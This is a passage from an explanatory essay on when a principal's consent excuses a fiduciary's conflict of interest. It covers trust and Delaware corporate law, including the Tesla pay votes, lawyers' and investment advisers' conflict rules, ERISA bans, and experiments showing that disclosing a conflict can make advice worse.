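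Delay can end a claim even if the beneficiary never approves of the breach. Under the defence of laches, courts of equity may refuse to help someone who waits unreasonably long while the other side relies on things staying as they are. Section 1005 of the Uniform Trust Code also sets fixed time limits. A beneficiary has one year to sue after the trustee sends her a report that adequately discloses a potential claim and tells her about the deadline. A report is adequate if it contains enough information for her to know of the claim, or enough that she should have inquired. A report that discloses too little to support her consent can therefore still start the one-year period, and she may lose the claim even if she reads the report without understanding it. The justification is that trustees cannot remain exposed to old disputes forever. Without an adequate report, the limit is generally five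 years from the end of the trust, of her interest in it or of the trustee's service.

### When thousands of stockholders decide

A company's stockholders cannot discuss a conflict with its directors face to face, so they vote. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has the most developed law on what such a vote can excuse. Normally, directors who approve a deal in which they have a personal interest must prove "entire fairness" if a stockholder sues, meaning that both the process and the price were fair. H2O's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* compares the effect of a stockholder vote with section 8.06. If the board discloses the material facts and disinterested stockholders approve the deal without coercion, the court defers to the board's business judgment. A challenger can then win only by proving waste, an exchange so one-sided that no sensible business person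 would agree to it.

The leading modern case is Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings (2015). The investment firm KKR managed a finance company and then bought it. KKR owned less than 1% of the company's shares, so the Delaware Supreme Court held that it was not a controlling stockholder and that a fully informed, uncoerced stockholder vote was enough for the court to defer to the board. The stockholders voted before the deal closed. Lawyers often call such votes ratification because the board has already decided, but the stockholders can still stop the deal, so their position is closer to Ana's before the switch than to her position a year later.

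A stockholder vote also lets a majority weaken the claims of everyone who voted no, whereas one trust beneficiary normally cannot forgive a trustee on behalf of the others. Delaware courts have been particularly wary of such votes when the conflicted party controls the company, since stockholders may fear retaliation if they refuse. By 2024 the courts would defer to a controller's deal only if an independent committee of directors and a majority of the minority stockholders both approved it, and only if both requirements were set before economic bargaining began.

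The state legislature relaxed this in March 2025 by amending section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Many saw the change as an attempt to keep companies from leaving the state, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). Most deals with a controller now need approval from either the committee or the disinterested stockholders, and only taking the company private requires both. The stockholders may approve a deal or ratify it, but their vote must still be informed and uncoerced. If the parties meet the conditions, the court cannot award damages or equitable relief, such as cancelling the deal.

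Opponents of SB 21 argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's powers and extinguished existing claims. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group on 27 February 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to seek approval from an informed committee, the minority stockholders, or both. A committee whose members understand a controller's conflict can therefore excuse it even if the stockholders do not understand it.

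### Two votes on Elon Musk's pay

Tesla's stockholders voted twice on the same pay plan, six years apart. The first vote, in March 2018, came before Elon Musk had earned anything under it. The plan gave him options in twelve instalments, each for 1% of the company's shares, as Tesla reached targets for its market value and revenue or earnings. The market value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion, and Tesla had been worth about $53 billion a year before the vote. Excluding the shares of Musk and his brother, stockholders cast 73% of their votes in favour.

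A stockholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. After a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the head of the Court of Chancery, ruled in January 2024 that Musk had controlled the negotiations although he had only 21.9% of the votes. She found no evidence that the board had bargained with him over the size of the plan. The 2018 vote did not help the directors, because stockholders had detailed information about what Musk would get but not about how the board had arrived at the plan. The proxy statement sent to them left that out, and it called key directors independent without disclosing their ties to Musk. McCormick cancelled the whole plan.

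Tesla then asked its stockholders to ratify it. The new proxy statement included her entire opinion, about 200 pages of findings against the people asking for approval. Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm* reports that 72% of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders in June 2024 were in favour. The directors asked the Chancellor to reverse her decision, and in December 2024 she refused on four grounds:

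- The court's rules did not allow the losing side to overturn a judgment with evidence that it had created after the trial.
- Ratification is a defence that a party must raise in time. McCarter & English's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Elon Musk's $55.8B Tesla Compensation Package Again* notes that the directors first raised it six years into the lawsuit.
- A stockholder vote alone could not excuse a deal with a conflicted controller.
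- The second proxy statement was also materially misleading.

The last ground is surprising because few principals have ever received so much information about a breach, but the Chancellor found several false or misleading statements in the document. Many of them matched the legal arguments the directors later made to her. Much of the problem was what stockholders were told about their legal position, including what their vote could achieve. A principal can know exactly what her fiduciary did and still be misled about the effect of forgiving him, which is a good reason for the Uniform Trust Code to require knowledge of rights as well as facts.

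The stockholders' reasons for voting yes are also hard to determine. The proxy statement warned that a replacement plan could result in an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. A stockholder might have approved the old plan to avoid that charge, without thinking that the directors had behaved properly in 2018. In agency law, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss does not excuse her agent.

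Lawyers disagreed about whether such a vote should count. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, called the idea that it could extinguish the judgment unprecedented in his brief to the Chancellor (Elson, 2024). The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Tesla Inc. Derivative Action* (2025) argues that the Chancellor's narrow view of ratification would curtail shareholder democracy. The foundation has a point, because the shareholders were deciding whether to enforce a claim that belonged to their company, and they had a judge's findings when they voted. But if a vote could reverse a judgment, a controller could fight the case to the end and seek shareholders' approval only after losing.

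The Delaware Supreme Court avoided the question when it reinstated the plan in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* on 19 December 2025. The justices held only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. Cancelling a transaction means putting both sides back where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work for which he would now receive nothing under the plan. Lord Justice Harman had made a similar point about Victor Holder's liabilities. Tornetta had not pursued any other remedy, so he received $1 in nominal damages.

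The justices left the Chancellor's finding of breach in place without endorsing it, and the opinion states that they had "varying views on the liability determination". The shareholder's lawyers went too far in describing the ruling as affirming the breach, in Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) more accurately describes the decision as leaving open both the fairness of the plan and the effect of the 2024 vote. The new section 144 did not apply because the lawsuit was already under way. Under its definition, a stockholder who cannot choose most of the board is a controller only if he has at least a third of the votes, so Musk would not have qualified.

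### Ana's good year

Suppose both of Ana's funds grew by 12% before fees in the year before she found the commission. Her $100,000 in fund B has become $111,400, while in fund A it would have become $111,900. She has $500 less than she should have, but her statement shows only the $11,400 gain. When she asks about the commission, her adviser replies, "Yes, the fund paid us about $400, and you've made more than $11,000." She may well tell him to keep the commission.

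If both funds had instead fallen by 12% before fees, she would have $87,400 rather than $87,900. The same breach would have cost her the same $500, but she would probably be much less forgiving. She can learn about the market from her experience of the year, but almost nothing about the adviser's loyalty. Tesla's stockholders had a similar difficulty in 2024, when they judged how the board had negotiated in 2018 already knowing that the company had met every target.

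Knowing the result can also help the principal. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can see how a transaction turns out before she decides whether to adopt it. In theory, Ana could keep fund B if it does well and hold the adviser responsible if it does badly. But the option is valuable only if she can tell which has happened, and to do that she has to compare her balance with what she would have had in fund A, not with her opening balance.

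If her adviser has not told her about fund A, she should not be bound by telling him to keep the money, because she doesn't know that she is missing a material fact. The answer is less certain if she says, "I'm sure there's more to this, but I'm happy with the result." He could argue that she knowingly took the risk, but her argument seems stronger, because he was still her fiduciary when he answered her question and he chose to talk about the gain rather than the cheaper fund.

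Simply leaving her money in fund B for a few weeks should not count as ratification either. The savings and the growth were already hers, so keeping them does not show that she accepts his commission. If she stays to avoid a penalty for leaving early, she is acting to prevent a loss, like the principal who filed a claim in the bankruptcy.

All this depends on Ana noticing the payment. An adviser who needs consent in advance has to raise the conflict himself, but one who hopes for ratification can keep quiet and see whether she finds out. If the commission never appears on a statement she reads, she will neither forgive him nor sue him, and he will keep the money. Tesla's stockholders learned what the first proxy statement had left out through a lawsuit and a trial, and Ana is unlikely to get either over $400.

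Most of the cost is still to come. If growth returns to 5% a year before fees, leaving her $111,400 in fund B for another 19 years would cost her about $24,000 compared with moving it to fund A now. Forgiving the first year's commission does not by itself permit the later ones. But DeMott notes that a principal's acceptance of similar acts can affect what her agent may reasonably think she wants, so the longer Ana says nothing, the more easily he can claim that she agreed. If she means to forgive only the first payment, she should tell him so in writing.

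## Which conflicts does the law refuse to leave to consent?

Courts usually examine a principal's consent only after she complains, and a principal who cannot understand the disclosure may never complain. Lawmakers and professional bodies have therefore added other safeguards for conflicts where consent is likely to protect the principal poorly. Some rules ban the conflict, while others let the principal agree only on fair terms or after a chance to get independent advice. Under one American rule, investment advisers must change a conflict that they cannot explain.

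These rules do not treat a principal who cannot follow a disclosure as incapable of deciding.

### Confusion is not incapacity

Under section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a person has capacity to act as a principal if she would have capacity to do the same thing in person. Ana could open an account and buy fund B herself without understanding its fees, and the purchase would bind her, so she has the capacity to let an adviser buy it for her.

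Legal tests of mental capacity depend on why a person cannot understand, as well as whether they can. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people who cannot understand, retain or weigh the information relevant to a decision, or cannot communicate a choice, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Ana's difficulty is instead that she has never studied finance. Even when a client has an impairment, her lawyer should first try explaining the information differently. Training materials from PLI, which runs courses for American lawyers, suggest breaking the information into smaller parts or giving less detail, so that the client can still decide whether to accept a settlement.

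Treating Ana as incapable would also hurt her. Under section 3.08, a principal's loss of capacity ends her agent's authority once the agent knows that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable, unless she has signed a document that preserves the authority. If not understanding the commission made Ana incapable, her adviser might be unable to invest her money at all. Most adults hire experts for things they do not understand, so this rule would stop them from getting help where they most need it.

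### What a lawyer may not ask a client to accept

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which most states have adopted with changes. *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law* explains that the ABA borrowed the term "informed consent" from medicine in 2002. Model Rule 1.0(e) defines it as a person's agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has adequately explained the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives.

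Unlike section 8.06, this definition expressly requires the lawyer to explain the alternatives. But it still concerns what the lawyer communicates. The official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* requires "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the client has adequate information, and a lawyer could make those efforts without succeeding.

Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, client consent is only one of four conditions for acting under a conflict between current clients, or between a client and the lawyer's own interests. The lawyer must reasonably believe that he can represent each affected client competently and diligently. No other law may prohibit the representation, and one client may not be making a claim against another in the same litigation. Each affected client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing. If any of the first three conditions is missing,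 the conflict is non-consentable, meaning that the client cannot waive it however well she understands it.

Clients cannot consent to having one lawyer represent both sides in court, because the ban protects the court's interest in a proper contest as well as the clients, and the court's interest is not theirs to waive. Judges rely on each side to present its own case vigorously and attack the other's, which one lawyer cannot do for both.

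The reasonable-belief requirement protects the client from a lawyer who cannot serve her properly. According to a committee comment in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7*, the lawyer must make this judgment before asking for consent, and a court can review it later. The comment cites Fiandaca v. Cunningham, a 1987 federal appeals case in which a legal aid organisation represented women prisoners who wanted the state to provide better facilities. The state offered them a building at a school for people with intellectual disabilities, but the organisation also represented the school's residents, who opposed the move. It could not advise the prisoners to accept without harming its other clients. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have disqualified the organisation.

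Sometimes a lawyer cannot ask for consent because he cannot reveal the facts. The ABA's commentary gives the example of a lawyer who represents two clients in related matters. If one client refuses to let him disclose what the other would need to know to decide, he may not ask the other to consent. The solicitors who acted for both the buyer and the seller of land were in this position once they knew about the buyer's fraud conviction.

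### Signing before the conflict exists

Law firms often ask new clients to agree in advance that the firm may represent other clients against them in unrelated matters. In *The Unintended Costs of Advance Waivers of Future Conflicts*, London writes that the ABA accepted such waivers reluctantly in 1993 and more broadly in 2005. She argues that they sidestep true informed consent because the conflict has not yet developed when the client signs.

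Whether an advance waiver works depends on how well the client reasonably understands its material risks. Under the ABA commentary quoted in CNA's *Advance Conflict Waivers*, a general, open-ended waiver is ordinarily ineffective because the client is unlikely to have understood those risks. A waiver is more likely to be effective if the client is an experienced user of legal services, particularly if another lawyer advises her on it and it covers only unrelated matters. The State Bar of Arizona notes that an inexperienced client will generally need a fuller explanation.

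This is closer to a test of comprehension than anything in section 8.06, but courts still have to infer from the client's experience what she understood, and they have disagreed about how much weight to give that experience. Daily Journal's *The Future of Advance Conflict Waivers in California* contrasts two cases. One court found that a client was sophisticated but that its "boilerplate" waiver was too vague for informed consent. Nearly a decade later, in Galderma v. Actavis (2013), a federal court in Texas upheld a similarly broad waiver by a multinational company whose in-house lawyers had represented it.

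Even an experienced client can lack the fact it needs to judge a conflict. In Sheppard Mullin v. J-M Manufacturing (2018), a law firm was defending J-M, a pipe manufacturer, against claims brought on behalf of about 200 public bodies. One of them, a water and sewer utility at Lake Tahoe, was also the firm's client in unrelated employment matters. The firm knew this when it took the case but did not tell J-M, relying instead on a clause in its engagement agreement under which J-M accepted that the firm might represent other clients, now or in the future, in matters involving J-M. The utility later got the firm disqualified, J-M stopped paying, and the firm won about $1.3 million in fees and interest in arbitration.

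The California Supreme Court set the award aside. J-M was a substantial company whose own lawyer had negotiated the agreement, but the court held that J-M had not given informed consent. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Legal Ethics Corner* quotes the court's test, requiring "disclosure of all material facts the attorney knows and can reveal". The firm had described a conflict it knew existed as only a possibility. The court held that this made the whole engagement agreement unenforceable, although the firm could still ask a lower court for the reasonable value of its work.

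The court did not decide whether J-M's waiver would have covered conflicts that arose later. It also did not have to consider a client who could not understand the undisclosed fact, because J-M would have understood its significance.

### When the lawyer is on the other side of the deal

Model Rule 1.8(a) applies when a lawyer does business with a client, for example by buying her house or taking shares in her company. The terms must be fair and reasonable to her, and he must set them out in writing in a way she can reasonably understand. He must also advise her in writing to consider consulting an independent lawyer and give her a reasonable opportunity to do so. She must then give informed consent, in a document she signs, to the essential terms and his role in the deal.

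The fairness requirement means that her signature cannot make a bad bargain valid. The independent lawyer is needed because the person explaining the deal stands to profit from it. A lawyer without that interest can read the terms for her and tell her whether to sign. She doesn't have to master the details, but she does have to recognise that the advice is worth paying for. If Ana could pay another adviser $500 to compare the two funds, the fee would be more than her adviser's first-year commission of $400, but far less than the $23,700 that fund B would cost her over 20 years. She might refuse because the $500 is the only one of the two costs she can see.

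ABA Model Rule 1.8(a) lets a client refuse independent legal advice before she does business with her lawyer. Rule 1.8(h) is stricter. It bars a lawyer from having a client give up in advance her right to sue him for malpractice, unless she has independent representation when she makes the agreement. A lawyer also may not draft a will that leaves him a substantial gift from a client who is not a relative, even if she has had advice and wants him to have it. The client will often be dead by the time anyone questions the gift, and so cannot explain what she understood.

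### When the adviser cannot explain the conflict

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) contains the closest existing rule for a principal who cannot understand the disclosure. It covers conflicts that are too complex to convey, which the SEC considers a particular difficulty with retail clients. If an adviser cannot disclose a conflict in a way that lets the client give informed consent, the adviser should eliminate the conflict or "adequately mitigate" it (Federal Register, 2019). Mitigating means changing the adviser's practices to reduce the conflict until proper disclosure and informed consent are possible.

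Suppose fund B pays Ana's adviser 0.40% a year on the total his clients hold there, rising to 0.50% of the whole total once it reaches $50 million. If his other clients hold $30 million, Ana's $100,000 earns him an extra $400 a year. If they hold $49.95 million, her money takes the total over the threshold and earns him an extra $50,450 a year. He could tell her the figure on the day she invests, but it would soon be out of date, because his incentive to keep her in the fund changes with the markets and with what his other clients do. He could eliminate the conflict by refusing all payments from funds, or mitigate it by accepting only a flat 0.40%, which he could explain in a sentence but would still need her consent to accept.

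The SEC's approach fits a client like Ana better than the lawyers' rules do. An adviser can owe her this duty even if he is honest and she is mentally competent, and he has to change his own behaviour rather than give her more documents. As early as 1948, the SEC held that Arleen Hughes, an adviser who was selling securities to her own clients, could not rely on an agreement that some of them did not understand. Even valid consent does not free an adviser from his duty to act in the client's best interest.

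The adviser decides whether his clients can understand the disclosure, and he may lose income if he decides that they cannot. When the SEC consulted on a draft of its interpretation of advisers' fiduciary duty, the fund manager Allianz replied that it had never encountered a conflict it could not fully and fairly disclose. In some circumstances, a client can consent by staying with the adviser after he discloses the conflict. K&L Gates' *SEC Publishes a Roadmap to Navigating the Investment Adviser Fiduciary Duty* (2019) reports that one SEC commissioner and the SEC's Investor Advocate thought the interpretation did not go far enough.

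The interpretation still stood in late 2026. In January, the head of the SEC's investment management division relied on it in remarks on proxy voting (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, 2026). In June, SEC staff cited it in a warning about advisers who recommended expensive fund share classes without mentioning cheaper ones, which is almost exactly what happened to Ana (Mondaq's *Show Me The Money*).

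The SEC has also used it in cases about "hedge clauses", which limit an adviser's liability in ways that may make clients think they have no right to sue. Akin's *Hedge Clauses In Focus* (2026) describes a January case against two firms called FamilyWealth. In October, Snowden Capital Advisors agreed to pay about $365,000 over a similar clause and incomplete disclosure of conflicts. Snowden's contracts said that clients kept any rights they had under securities law, but National Law Review's *The SEC Still Reads the Fine Print* explains that, in the SEC's view, such a sentence does not cure a misleading clause in a retail contract. In earlier orders, the SEC had noted that retail clients might find such sentences hard to understand.

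None of these cases involved an adviser who had fully disclosed a conflict to a client who could not understand the disclosure. According to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, as of March 2026, all but one of the fiduciary cases under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, rested on the duty to disclose conflicts that the US Supreme Court recognised in 1963, not on the broader account of 2019. Advisers therefore have little reason to fear a case based on the instruction to eliminate or mitigate conflicts, although it is official policy. The instruction is also only the SEC's reading of a statute, and judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in 2024.

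### Pension plans and the core of a trust

American pension law bans some conflicts even if the member consents. Section 406 of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) forbids the people who run a workplace pension plan to use its assets in their own interest, act for someone whose interests oppose the plan's, or take payments from anyone dealing with the plan in connection with its assets. It also bans most sales, loans and service contracts between the plan and insiders such as the employer. If Ana's $100,000 were in a workplace plan and her adviser were one of its fiduciaries, the ban on payments would apply to the money he gets from fund B, even if she signed a consent form.

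The US Supreme Court explained the reason in Commissioner v. Keystone Consolidated Industries (1993), which concerned a matching ban in the tax code. A company had transferred truck terminals to its pension plans instead of paying the cash it owed them. The court held that Congress had meant to bar this kind of transaction categorically because it was likely to injure the plan. Thousands of members could lose money if the property proved hard to sell or worth less than the company claimed. Most would never have heard of the deal, and one member cannot sensibly consent for the others.

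An absolute ban would make pension plans almost impossible to run, since even the firm that keeps their records counts as an insider. Congress therefore wrote exemptions into the Act, including one for necessary services at a reasonable price, and let the Department of Labor grant more. The department must first find that an exemption is workable, in the interests of the plan and its members, and protective of the members' rights. Officials therefore make the judgment that agency law leaves to the principal. In Cunningham v. Cornell University (2025), the Supreme Court held that when members sue, the plan's fiduciaries must prove that an exemption applies. Courts allow members to release claims over past breaches, but a release does not make the transaction lawful.

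English trust law has a much smaller set of duties that nobody can waive. In Armitage v Nurse (1997), trustees relied on a clause in a family settlement that excused them from liability for any loss except one caused by their own "actual fraud". The Court of Appeal upheld the clause, even for gross negligence, but Lord Justice Millett held that trustees owe an "irreducible core of obligations", which includes a duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries. He reasoned that there would be no trust if the beneficiaries could not enforce even that.

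His argument was about what a trust is, and did not depend on what anyone had understood. It allows many conflicts. A beneficiary can agree to let an honest trustee buy trust property, and the person who sets up the trust can authorise it in advance. The core would protect Ana from a trustee who cheated her, but not from one who honestly believed that fund B was a good choice and had her valid consent to take the commission.

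The SEC has a similar rule for investment advisers. A client can agree to limit the service or accept a particular conflict, but she cannot waive the whole fiduciary duty or all conflicts at once, however sophisticated she is. The Federal Register text quotes the Restatement's explanation that a sweeping release may not rest on an informed judgment and exposes the principal to exploitation she could not have foreseen. She has a better chance of seeing the risk when the adviser asks her about a specific transaction.

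### Is it paternalistic to refuse consent?

These rules sometimes override people who know what they want. In Wheat v. United States (1988), a man charged with drug offences wanted a lawyer who already represented two others accused in the same conspiracy. All three agreed to waive the conflict, but the trial judge refused to allow the representation, and the US Supreme Court upheld his decision 5–4. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that it is hard to predict before a trial how such conflicts will develop, and suggested that the lawyers most willing to seek waivers may be those who explain them least carefully. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the majority had given too little weight to an informed and voluntary choice.

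Business clients have a good argument for being allowed to waive future conflicts in advance. Jackson & Campbell's *Beware Open-Ended Advance Waivers* describes the view that large organisations with their own lawyers can negotiate with law firms as equals. The law firm Stinson presents an advance waiver as part of the bargain under which a firm takes on a client. Without one, a big firm might turn away a small job in case it later prevented the firm from acting for someone else. The ABA's commentary largely accepts this argument by treating waivers from experienced clients more favourably.

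If the law refuses to accept clients' consent to a conflict, people with modest savings may get no advice. On the earlier assumptions, fund B leaves any investor about 9% worse off after 20 years than fund A. Someone with $5,000 would therefore do better with a free adviser who recommended fund B than with an equally good one who recommended fund A but charged more than about $456 upfront. Britain banned commissions on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012. In March 2016, a review by the Treasury and the FCA found that advice was often not cost-effective for people with small sums to invest. The ban was one reason, because it removed a way of spreading the cost, but advice also takes time to give, whoever pays for it.

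The main reply to the charge of paternalism is that these rules restrict the fiduciary more than the principal. Ana can still buy fund B herself, and a rule against commissions only stops her adviser from profiting when he recommends it. The case for respecting her consent also depends partly on her being the best judge of her own interests, and she is a poor judge of a conflict she cannot understand.

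This does not help the saver with $5,000, who may lose her only affordable adviser. An outright ban is easiest to justify where the conflict is likely to do serious harm and clients can find affordable, unconflicted help. Elsewhere, a flat commission or an exemption with a cap on fees might preserve the service while limiting the damage. Either would require someone other than the client to estimate the conflict's likely cost to her.

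## Does disclosure protect people from conflicted advisers?

The usual justification for letting a client consent to a conflict of interest is that she can allow for it once she knows about it. Economists and psychologists have tested this by disclosing a conflict to some people, hiding it from others and comparing their decisions. In several of the best-known experiments, people who learned of the conflict made worse decisions than those who did not. Disclosure worked better when advisers could give up the conflict, because many did so rather than admit it.

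A lot of regulation depends on whether disclosure protects people. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

### Do people read what they receive?

Software companies often put their licence terms online, where shoppers can read them before buying. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 such companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Because the terms were easy to find, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding them.

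Their result undermines a common defence of small print, that a few careful readers will buy elsewhere and so force sellers to offer everyone decent terms. A seller with 10,000 shoppers would risk losing only ten or twenty of them over its terms, and most of those would only have glanced at the licence.

Ignoring the licence for a cheap program may be sensible, though. Ana has $100,000 at stake and an adviser who can talk to her, and presumably far more than one client in 500 would listen to him. The software shoppers are a better guide to what happens when a firm discloses its commission in the middle of a long contract, as in Mr Johnson's finance papers. Most experiments on conflicts put the disclosure where people can hardly miss it, so they test what people do once they have noticed it.

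### Mortgage customers and the broker's commission

An American mortgage broker could earn a payment from the lender, called a yield spread premium, by arranging a loan at a higher interest rate than the lender's standard one. In 2002 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed requiring brokers to disclose this payment. HUD was concerned that brokers were putting borrowers into these loans without the borrowers' knowledge and keeping the money instead of using it to reduce the borrowers' upfront costs. Lenders who dealt directly with the public would not have had to disclose anything similar, even if they charged and earned the same amounts.

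Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the idea on more than 500 recent mortgage customers. Both were economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. They showed each customer the costs of two hypothetical loans and asked which was cheaper and which the customer would choose. Two groups saw only the costs. Three other groups also saw a version of the commission disclosure on one loan. That loan represented a broker's loan but wasn't labelled as one. Everyone did the test twice, once with the broker's loan cheaper and once with both loans costing the same.

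| | Without the disclosure | With the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | About 90% | 63–72% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Would choose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Saw that two equal loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |

The commission did not affect the cost of either loan, and customers could see both costs. Many still seem to have counted the commission as an extra charge or taken it as a sign of a bad deal. When the two loans cost the same, about 60% of those who saw the disclosure picked one anyway, and at least three-quarters of these picked the one without a commission. Moving the disclosure to a second page did not solve the problem, and neither did new wording from FTC staff. With that wording, 27% chose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% for HUD-influenced wording in the same layout.

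Ana could easily make this mistake. Suppose her adviser offers her fund C, which charges 0.50% a year and pays him a commission, and fund D, which charges 0.60% and pays him nothing. If she chooses fund D to avoid the commission, she will have about $4,600 less after 20 years, assuming 5% annual growth before fees. In the Hurstanger case, Lord Justice Tuckey thought that telling the borrowers the amount of the commission would make them appreciate the conflict. Even if he was right, borrowers who appreciate a conflict can still choose the wrong loan.

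Participants were randomly assigned to see the disclosure or not, so the FTC staff's earlier criticism of HUD's proposal is unlikely to explain such large differences. A better objection is that only one of the two loans carried a disclosure. If direct lenders had also had to reveal what they earned, customers might have been less suspicious of brokers. The experiment also did not test how brokers would respond, and some might have cut their commissions if they had to disclose them. Lacko and Pappalardo warned against treating their results as a forecast for the real market, because their simplified forms made the disclosure easy to notice.

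Three years later, the same economists had more success with price disclosures. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), they interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers in depth and tested current and prototype forms on more than 800. According to the FTC, the study showed that better disclosures can significantly help consumers recognise what a loan costs.

Disclosure can probably help people with costs more easily than with conflicts of interest. A well-designed form can make the cost of a loan hard to miss, but it cannot state how much a commission influenced the broker's recommendation, because nobody knows how much it did.

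### The coin-jar experiment

The mortgage customers read about a commission but never dealt with a broker. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had some people give advice and others receive it, to see how disclosure affected both the advice and the person receiving it. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full figures.

The task for the 147 participants, all undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, was to guess the value of six jars of coins. As in real life, advisers knew more than the people relying on them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser then wrote down a suggested value for another student, the estimator, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from about three feet away.

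Student estimators guessed the value of jars worth $18.16 on average, with suggestions from student advisers. An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing for an error of more than $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they also wanted an accurate guess. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. About half of the estimators with conflicted advisers saw a note under the suggestion, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser was paid.

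| Average per jar | Same interests | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

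Conflicted advisers exaggerated even when the estimators had not been warned, but they exaggerated much more when they knew the estimators had been, raising their average suggestion by $4. With disclosure, the estimators' guesses were about $2.50 further from the suggestions, a change that was not statistically significant and was too small to make up for the worse advice. Estimators earned about a fifth less with disclosure, and advisers about a quarter more. Both of these differences narrowly missed statistical significance, but the increase in the estimators' errors was clearly significant.

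Disclosure seems to have left the estimators unsure how far to mark the advice down, and their guesses varied widely. With disclosure, the average guess in the table was $18.14, almost exactly the true average, but this doesn't show that disclosure helped them, because high and low guesses cancel out in an average. If one estimator is $7 too high and another is $7 too low, their average is perfect but neither earns anything.

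Cain acknowledges that the jars also posed a problem. Students tended to undervalue them, so an exaggerated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one, and discounting it could make an estimate less accurate. He and his colleagues therefore ran a second study with 261 people and four real houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Estimators got detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for all four. Conflicted advisers who had to disclose wrote out the disclosure by hand.

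The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,137 and those with a disclosed one $255,394. This time, estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice significantly, which tended to bring them closer to the right price. But the advice had become so much worse that disclosure still reduced what they earned, as it had with the jars.

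### Why people correct too little and advisers exaggerate

People's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just seen, even if they know it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one demonstration that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe. People with higher numbers tended to guess later years.

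Cain and Moore tested whether a warning could counteract anchoring. They showed 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, then asked them to estimate the true quantities, such as the population of the United States. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high or low answer from them. Others read only that its source "may" have been trying to influence them, a warning as vague as the notices many firms use. The misleading figures shifted the students' answers up or down as usual, and none of the warnings had a significant effect. The SEC objects to "may" in such notices, but the blunter warning worked no better in this small, unpublished experiment.

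Even a client who could ignore an anchor would not know how much to correct for her adviser's bias. If Ana learns that fund B pays her adviser 0.40%, she still has to guess how tempting he finds the money and how seriously he takes his duty to her. He may not know himself, because much of the bias that conflicts cause is unconscious. She may also believe that conflicts affect other advisers but not him. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine this of their own doctor.

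*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on two reasons advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure. The first is strategy. An adviser who expects his client to subtract $4 from his suggestion can add $4 beforehand. The second is moral licensing, where doing something honest makes a person feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. An adviser who has warned his client may feel that she can now look after herself.

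Disclosing a conflict does not end an adviser's legal duties to the client, but it can relieve the guilt that would otherwise have restrained him. This effect, called moral licensing, is worrying because it can influence even an adviser who would never deliberately inflate a figure.

### Following advice that one distrusts

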